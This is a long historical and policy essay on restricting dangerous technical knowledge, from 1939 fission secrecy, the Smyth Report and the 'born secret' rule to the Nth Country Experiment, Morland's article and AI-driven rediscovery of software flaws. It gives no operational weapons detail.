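# Controlling the designs of dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to AI systems that invent

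## What a blueprint is and how states restrict one

For most of a century, governments and scientists have tried to keep certain knowledge from spreading because someone could use it to build a weapon or break a critical system. Most arms control restricts objects, such as missiles that inspectors count and centrifuge parts that customs officers stop in shipment. Controls on knowledge cover things that are harder to count, such as a journal article, a patent application, a computer file, a conversation between colleagues or the output of an AI model. The best-known case is the atomic bomb. Later disputes concerned encryption, engineered viruses, files for 3D-printing guns and, in 2026, weaknesses that AI models found in encryption.

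In this field, a blueprint is information that would let someone with materials and ordinary skill build a dangerous technology or carry out an attack. A blueprint inventor is a person, organisation or AI system that originates such information instead of copying it. Much of this information is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. For example, a precise description of a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it or an engineer repair it.

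### What a builder needs

Making a working device takes five things: a principle, a design, instructions, tacit knowledge, and materials and equipment. The principle is the idea that makes the device work. The design specifies its parts and dimensions, and the instructions give the steps for making it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that words or symbols can express. The principle, design and instructions all fit that definition, so a document or computer file can contain them.

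Having one of the five does not supply the others, as the history of a harmless laser shows. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electrical discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with a discharge that ran across the laser's axis, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study in the sociology of science, traced how seven British laboratories set about building their own.

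The laser's principle was simple once someone had thought of it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it was standard in any laser laboratory, and anyone who had already built the early version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had made one work from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a group with a working laser, or had taken on someone from such a group. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

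Harry Collins described one of the missing pieces decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire may be. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) kept the laser from firing. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode. The laboratories with working lasers often could not have explained what mattered, even if asked. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used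 lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

A lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive but does not stop it, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. This barrier also weakens over time as manufacturers build skill into equipment. Each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" when the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, was new, but laboratories now buy a machine. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, calls the same process in software "deskilling" and sets out a scale of availability, from an idea through a detailed paper and a trained model to a ready-made product, with each step lowering the skill that a stranger needs.

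MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to redo some of the inventing. The physicist Ahmad Shariati doubts that states can control tacit knowledge. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, points out that such knowledge becomes explicit as soon as somebody writes it down, so a state that wants to control it has to censor books and journals too. People also produce new knowledge, so a country cut off from foreign training can still work things out, with some delay.

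### The means of control

States, funders and researchers have used eight main means to restrict blueprints.

- Voluntary silence is an agreement among researchers or editors to withhold results. Nobody faces a penalty for breaking it, so a single laboratory that disagrees can end it.
- Classification means that a government marks information secret, shows it only to people it has vetted, and can prosecute those who pass it on. In the United States the ordinary rules cover only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, under the executive order that Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints. Information on nuclear weapons is the exception, since the law treats it as secret from the moment anyone creates it.
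- A secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention, and the patent office grants no patent while the order lasts. It can reach a private inventor who has never taken government money, though only one who applies for a patent.
- Export control covers "technology" as well as goods, and in US rules that word means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending a drawing abroad may require a licence, and so may explaining it to a foreign colleague at home. Information that is already public generally falls outside the rules.
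- Under prepublication review a researcher submits work to an authority before it appears, by choice or because a contract or a law requires it. The reviewer may ask for cuts or a delay, or object to publication altogether.
- Criminal law on instructions punishes people who spread them or, in some countries, merely hold them. US federal law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use the lesson for a violent crime. British terrorism law also covers collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the collector has a reasonable excuse.
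- Funding conditions tie a grant to rules on what the researcher may do or publish. They bind only those who take the money.
- Restricted access leaves the information with its holder, who lets chosen people use it under supervision. An AI developer does this by keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own servers and answering requests through a filtered service.

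Nearly all of these restrictions control how explicit knowledge passes from one person to another, and they can only be applied to a known person or institution. None of them prevents someone the state doesn't know about from having the same idea independently.

### Information hazards and the case against secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the general term for this danger, "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of a fission bomb, or the news that one has worked, may be all a capable group needs. An attention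 hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public, which can help an adversary find the most effective of countless ways to do damage. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Bostrom leaves open whether an information hazard justifies secrecy, and adds that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, argues that if every use of a piece of information would be wrong, and there is no other reason to spread it, then spreading it is wrong too. Müller's example is a method for killing all life on Earth at once. The argument holds for that example, but much depends on whether there are other reasons to spread the information. People who could build a defence often need to know what they are defending against,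 which is a strong reason to share a dual-use blueprint with at least some of them.

The fullest official case against secrecy came from a task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), whose members included the hydrogen-bomb physicist Edward Teller. It told the Pentagon that it could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. The task force argued that classification slows a country's own engineers by keeping results from them, lets mistakes go unnoticed by stifling critical discussion, and isolates weapons scientists from their peers. It thought secrecy more effective against friends than against determined enemies, and noted that elaborate American and Soviet precautions had not delayed British and Chinese hydrogen bombs for long.

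As evidence of the harm secrecy does, the Defense Science Board cited the American lead in microwave electronics and computing, which grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. This is the judgement of experienced people rather than a measurement, since nobody can know how those fields would have developed if the research had stayed secret. The task force considered complete openness impractical. It wanted research left open and secrecy concentrated near what it called the "blueprint" stage, on detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. It also wanted weaknesses in working systems kept secret until someone had fixed them, but warned that this secrecy can itself keep people from recognising the problem.

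The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz went further in a 1989 essay. According to the summary in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, he argued that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even in a contest with an adversary. The manual *Security Classification of Information* records a counterexample from Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. The United States worked on submarine detection for years and kept the work secret, and Bush thought the country was fortunate to have done so in the Second World War.

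### How long a secret lasts

The manual states that classification "buys time". How much time depends on leaks, spies and whether others reach the same idea independently. Canada built two versions of the TEA laser in 1968 and kept both classified for two years. According to Collins, a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind on the later, more sophisticated version, but the simpler early one seems never to have occurred to them.

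A simple model makes the time explicit. Suppose that m rivals are searching, and that each finds the idea at a rate of λ per year. If they search independently their rates add, so the first rediscovery arrives at a rate of mλ. The mean time to rediscovery is then 1/(mλ), and the chance that the idea is still secret after t years is

exp(−mλt).

If five rivals each have a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year, their combined rate is 0.5 and the mean time to rediscovery is two years. Better tools that make every rival ten times faster would cut the mean to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If defenders need six months to prepare, the chance that the secret lasts that long is about 78% at the slower rate and about 8% at the faster one. To get back to 78%, the defenders would have to prepare in a tenth of the time, about eighteen days.

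The model also helps interpret older estimates. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for five years on average, but advised against relying on secrecy for vital information beyond one year. These figures are consistent because, if secrets leak at a constant rate, an average of five years implies an 18% chance of losing the secret within the first year, which is a high risk for vital information.

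The formula assumes no leaks, constant rates and independent searches. Leaks are the easiest to include, by adding their rate to mλ. *Security Classification of Information* estimates that the probability of a leak to an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, and perhaps with the square of that number for careless talk among colleagues. A large project's secret may therefore leak long before any rival has the idea.

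Constant rates are more doubtful. The best measurements are of software flaws, because researchers can date each discovery. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a stock of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after fourteen years. A constant rate matching the one-year figure would give about 56% after fourteen years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7% overall, and found that for Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Both patterns probably arise because some flaws are in places that many people search and others are not, so no single λ fits them all.

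AI tools push the rates up. CyberScoop reported that the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, even though none of the major flaw-hunting models was running for that whole period. Attackers had exploited only 14 of these vulnerabilities, about the same share as for flaws in general, so a second discovery does not always lead to an attack.

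AI also undermines the assumption of independence, and this may matter more. When software developers learn of a flaw, they usually work under an embargo, an agreed period of silence while they prepare a fix. In April 2026, the open-source developer Stanley (2026) started a thread on a public security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asking whether embargoes still had a point for flaws that researchers find with language models, since anyone else with such a model could presumably find them too. Greg KH (2026) replied in the same thread that Linux kernel developers were already receiving reports of the same flaw from different groups within a few days. Bagnall (2026), also in the thread, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

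Not everyone on the list agreed. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a contributor who signed as ROI AI (2026) said they had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and had not yet heard of a duplicate. At Samba's rate, the chance of that would be under 1%, so either projects differ a great deal or some replies had not yet come in. These are developers' impressions, not a survey, but the mechanism is plausible. The λ in the formula is an average over all ideas, but the secret that matters is one a model has already found, and a rival who asks a similar model a similar question is much more likely than average to find it too. If the model tends to miss a flaw, a rival using it is less likely than average to find that flaw, and five teams using it may search little better than one.

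Some coordination is still useful despite the faster rediscovery of flaws. Bagnall noted that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published repair, which gives a program's users more reason to install the repair at the same time. Keeping a flaw secret for a short time may still be worthwhile if defenders can act in that time.

Assessing any attempt to restrict a blueprint therefore requires knowing who originated the design, what the authorities restricted, how long the restriction held, and what was lost because of it. The originator matters because most means of control depend on employing, funding or prosecuting someone. The authorities may have restricted a principle that fits in a sentence or a set of drawings that fills a room, and the drawings are much easier to guard. How long the restriction held means little without knowing how long the defenders needed.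 The losses are usually the hardest to establish, since much of what was lost is work that people would have done if they had had the restricted information.

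## Nuclear fission from voluntary silence to secrecy by law, 1939–1954

Secrecy about the atomic bomb began with physicists, before any government asked for it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany for Britain when Hitler took power, pressed hardest for it. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hitting an atomic nucleus made it release two more neutrons, each of those could hit another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply. He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

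Few took him seriously. British physicists disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

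In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei with neutrons in Berlin, and Hahn published almost at once. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before that. Once the news of fission was out, three more reached the idea independently within about a week. The rate rose from about 0.3 people a year to about 150 a year. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that publishing fission made the chain reaction several hundred times easier to think of.

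### Szilard's letter and the French reply

Szilard was by then in New York, where he took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

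On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main rival group in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his fission work without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

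The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard replied that no one had yet published the number that mattered, which was how many neutrons each fission released.

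At the end of March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the scheme, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

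Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard explained that those were delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled back that they would publish. Weart interviewed the team and found other reasons for the decision. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, the group needed to be first to win funding for nuclear power, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also thought a bomb was many years off.

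Their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Two days later, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives, and by 29 April an official conference on uranium was meeting in Berlin. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson warned his government.

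Weart's judgment that the scheme came "within an inch of success" seems generous. The scheme left out German and Soviet physicists, who had also read about fission, and groups in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the principle of a reactor between June 1939 and February 1940. A pact might have gained some months, and those could still have mattered, since war broke out in September 1939 and the countries fighting it then stopped publishing on fission anyway.

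### The review committee of 1940

The United States was neutral, and its journals stayed open. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, an admiral sitting in suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own long paper on reactors. He also thought that young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers should receive extra pay.

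In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold the paper. In June, however, the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists reporting the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The two had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

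Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used a seat on the National Research Council to set up a review committee. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The committee cleared the harmless papers and passed the others to a small group of researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. This promise protected authors' priority, which had been one of the French concerns. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission without legal authority. The fall of France made editors willing to cooperate.

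The plutonium secret lasted longer in some countries than in others. Ord dates the German version of the idea to July 1940, two months after Turner's paper, and the British one to early 1941. Soviet scientists learned of plutonium only in 1943, through spies, although the neptunium article had been in print for three years. But Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the very shortage of American articles on the nucleus in 1940 and 1941 led a Soviet specialist to conclude that the United States had made the subject secret.

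### The graphite measurements

The best-known result that American physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The two serious candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway. Physicists measure absorption as a cross-section, given here in millibarns, and a moderator needs a low one.

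In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson put the neutron absorption of pure carbon at 3.0 millibarns, which made graphite look very promising. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result quiet. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him too. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity. They measured 9.2 millibarns, subtracted what they took to be the effect of impurities, and arrived at 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a working reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

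For decades historians treated this as the great success of the silence. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist makes a similar argument, and in 2020 Reed still attributed the German choice to Bothe's error. Park, Herzele and Koeth reexamined the German reports, recalculated the measurements with modern data, and reached a different conclusion in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024).

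| Measurement | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| German graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe's figure for neutron absorption was far too high for pure carbon but roughly right for German graphite. To measure the impurities, he had burned a sample and tested the ash. Much of the boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, escaped during the burning, so he attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. Fermi had run the same ash test about two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled by the result. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but the graphite manufacturer's physicist told him this was unlikely. Fermi's own absorption figure of 3.0 was close to the truth mostly by luck, because experimental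 errors lowered it. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

Park and colleagues argue that materials were the deciding factor. Over the winter of 1941–42, American physicists found a supplier in Pennsylvania whose graphite came from unusually pure petroleum coke, and the government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. In December 1941, stalled outside Moscow, the German Army decided to support uranium work only if it promised results in the foreseeable future. In its review two months later, the army acknowledged that impurities had affected Bothe's sample, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

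The German programme already had much of what it would have learned from the paper the Americans withheld. Werner Heisenberg, its leading theorist, had predicted a figure of 3.0 for carbon in 1939. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's test. Bothe apparently never heard of the finding directly, because the German Army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but nobody who needed it seems to have noticed.

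A measurement published under Fermi's name would have carried more weight than any of these, and might have sent German physicists looking for purer graphite a year earlier. It is doubtful that they would have found it, but possible. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. On present evidence, the silence probably contributed to the German choice but was not the main cause. It also kept the result from an ally, Britain, whose scientists had dismissed graphite too until the Americans told them of their mistake.

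### From the journals to the Army

Control passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the Army. The civilian National Defense Research Committee, founded in June 1940, introduced compartmentalisation, which limited each person to the information their job required. Quist suggests that the committee's scientists did this partly to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, enforced the rule strictly.

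Szilard, who had started the push for secrecy, told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by more than a year. He said that if American scientists had been free to compare notes, they could have realised in the autumn of 1940 that enough uranium-235 for a bomb was obtainable. Instead they heard it from the British in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without this delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, and part of the delay occurred simply because the head of the American uranium committee filed the British report without showing it to his scientists.

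### What the Smyth Report released

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens could not decide nuclear policy without basic facts. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. About half a million people had worked on the project, and Groves feared that many small leaks would end secrecy unless these workers knew exactly what they could discuss, as Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report*. He also wanted more names in the text, because scientists who felt denied credit might reveal secrets while claiming it.

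The censors' rules were the first written for declassifying information about the bomb. They allowed facts that were already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Most of the nuclear physics passed. Groves cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry because an ordinary scientist could hardly do that work without materials available only inside the project, according to a letter from Smyth that appears in Wellerstein (2012), *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*. The censors also removed the work on the weapon itself, including implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. The Smyth Report has only two paragraphs on the plutonium works at Hanford, which used a fifth of the project's resources.

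This was a sensible place to draw the line. It released what a good physicist elsewhere could work out and withheld what people had learned only by running huge plants and handling rare materials, much as the Defense Science Board would recommend in 1970. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* also ended the graphite secret by naming graphite and uranium as the route the Americans had chosen.

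The report was of limited use to the Soviet Union, whose spies had already supplied most of its contents, though it helped confirm what they had sent. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, an operating problem that the censors had meant to leave out, and they deleted the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

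### Whether there was an atomic secret

Many Americans believed that their country had a secret that other countries could get only by stealing it. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that any such secret lay mainly in "the details of construction of the bombs themselves" and in manufacturing. He argued that the government could not keep the science from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists.

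Estimates of how long a monopoly would last differed widely. Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in 1944 that a capable nation could catch up in three or four years. The Franck Report, which scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent to the War Department in June 1945, also estimated that Soviet scientists would need only a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. Groves thought they might need twenty years.

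The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The scientists' forecast was the better one, but the date does not show how long independent invention would have taken, because spies had given the Soviet programme detailed designs. The programme also had trouble getting uranium, and its scientific head thought that captured German supplies had brought the first reactor forward by about a year.

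The United States revealed that an atomic bomb could be built when it dropped one. Ord argues that this was among the most important secrets, since a government that does not know whether a bomb is possible risks spending a fortune for nothing. The Soviet programme expanded immediately after Hiroshima.

### Born secret

Wellerstein told Grace that the wartime scientists, and even military planners, expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Congress instead made the secrecy permanent through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft of the Act would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but a witness warned that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Smyth's censors had separated them one passage at a time, but legislators could not find a general rule for doing so. News of Soviet espionage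 in Canada and the United States then strengthened the case for strict control, and the final Act restricted nearly everything.

It created a legal category called Restricted Data. In the 1954 Act, which replaced the first one, this means all data concerning

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons,
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, or
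- the use of that material to produce energy,

except for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The 1946 wording was similar, but did not mention design.

Because the definition covers "all data," Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. No official has to decide that it needs protection, and the government's basic power is to release it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, so it covers the work of a company or a student as well as that of a weapons laboratory, and it later raised awkward questions about private inventors and AI models. A person without a security clearance could in theory work out some Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

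According to Quist, the reasoning was that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that control had to begin at once. In 1946 this seemed less drastic than it does now, because the government owned almost all the fissionable material in the country and most nuclear research took place inside its secret programme.

The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data, but not to originate it, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Under the 1954 Act, someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life, and the original text allowed a death sentence if the jury recommended one. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way faces up to ten years. Government employees and contractors who pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person commit a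 lesser offence, punishable by a fine, which requires no proof of intent or "reason to believe".

Prosecution comes too late to stop a publication, so the Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break it. The government did not use this power of prior restraint against an unwilling publisher until 1979. A request was usually enough. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency the 1946 Act had put in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

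By 1954 the government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had promised in his Atoms for Peace speech to share civilian nuclear technology abroad. That year's Atomic Energy Act kept the born secret rule but made data easier to declassify. The Commission could previously declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The Act let it do so if publication posed no "undue risk" to them, and required it to review its secrets continuously. The Commission and the Defense Department could also move information on the military use of nuclear weapons into a separate category, so that officers could see it with ordinary military clearances.

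Officials read the Act as barring them from reclassifying data they had released. They declassified a great deal between 1955 and 1978, and some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrets, restrict some of this information again without classifying it.

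## Bomb designs worked out from public sources, 1964–1979

Under the Atomic Energy Acts, a bomb design is secret no matter who produces it, but people without access to secret information could still try to work one out. Soon after World War II, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania held seminars on the bomb using prewar papers and the Smyth Report. None of them was an expert, which was the point of the exercise, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. In the 1960s, the US government tried a more demanding version of this exercise.

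### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts in the early 1960s worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an indefinite number of states would follow the first four in acquiring the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn how much of an obstacle secrecy was. The question, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), was whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified information alone.

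The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, has reconstructed the rules from heavily censored reports. The physicists could read only open literature, though the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical help. Their goal was to design a weapon that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion and that a small nation could build in small numbers to increase its influence abroad. A committee monitored them and communicated only in writing, so that nobody could reveal information through facial expressions. The physicists all received high-level security clearances, because under the born secret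 rule any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists, working part-time, finished a draft report in December 1966 and put their design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after about three person-years of effort. The design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and the other weapons laboratories in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn whether they had succeeded until after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled the weapon designer James Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

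The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design would not stop a small team of able physicists. The physicists said that, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research on related subjects. But when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected strictly for independent research, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The work could also have taken less than three years, since they chose a harder problem than they had to, partly because it interested them more.

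Nobody built the device, so the claim that it would have worked rests on the judgement of the laboratory's own experts. Only one team worked on the design, with no second team given access to secrets for comparison. The physicists also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks they noticed there and in the open literature. Government censors have withheld the report's bibliography and conclusions, so outsiders cannot check how much the design relied on any particular source.

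The team did not have to obtain any nuclear material, which would have been by far the hardest part. An appendix to the report estimates that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. A country that could afford this could easily find three physicists, so keeping the design secret added little to the delay that building the plants would cause.

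### The Phillips paper

In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, attempted something similar for a junior-year paper. Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer, had argued that nuclear material was the only real barrier between a terrorist group and a crude bomb. Phillips reasoned that if an average student could design one on paper, the government would have to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper, on condition that he would pass on nothing classified, and gave it an A. Phillips worked from declassified reports and basic physics, and got the rest by telephoning companies under false pretences.

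It was a much weaker test than Livermore's. Dyson later wrote that the sketch of the bomb was "far too sketchy" for anyone to ask sensibly whether it would explode. He was frightened instead by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information.

Many accounts add that the government classified the paper. Time magazine wrote that it "had to be classified", and Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. Neither account cites a document or an order, and the story is probably false. Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself, and neither the FBI nor any other agency seized it. The alumni columnist Gregg Lange mentions no official action against the paper in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, though he describes how Dyson and Phillips took the story to the press and how Phillips politely turned down French and Pakistani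 requests for a copy. Time's account is also unreliable about Pakistan's role, saying that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. In fuller accounts, someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips then went to the FBI.

The born secret rule may explain the confusion, since it would have made any Restricted Data in the paper secret without an official having to classify it.

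### How Howard Morland assembled the article

The hydrogen bomb is far more powerful than the atomic bomb and harder to design. The Livermore physicists believed their atomic bomb design was credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". By 1979, only five countries had hydrogen bombs.

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, assigned the subject to Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. According to the Kirkus review of his memoir, Morland wanted to present readers with "a real, substantial, solid, mechanical bomb, not a mere idea".

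*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how Morland worked. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who commented on his draft and later helped the defence. Over six months, Morland went through the Congressional Record, interviewed Energy Department officials, visited weapons factories and museums, and tried out his conclusions on physicists who had no access to hydrogen bomb secrets and so could comment freely on what seemed plausible.

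The four found serious errors in the draft, along with some ideas that were new to them but that they thought any competent physicist working on the problem would reach. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or other numbers, and a country starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. They also thought Morland could have made the case against secrecy with far less technical detail.

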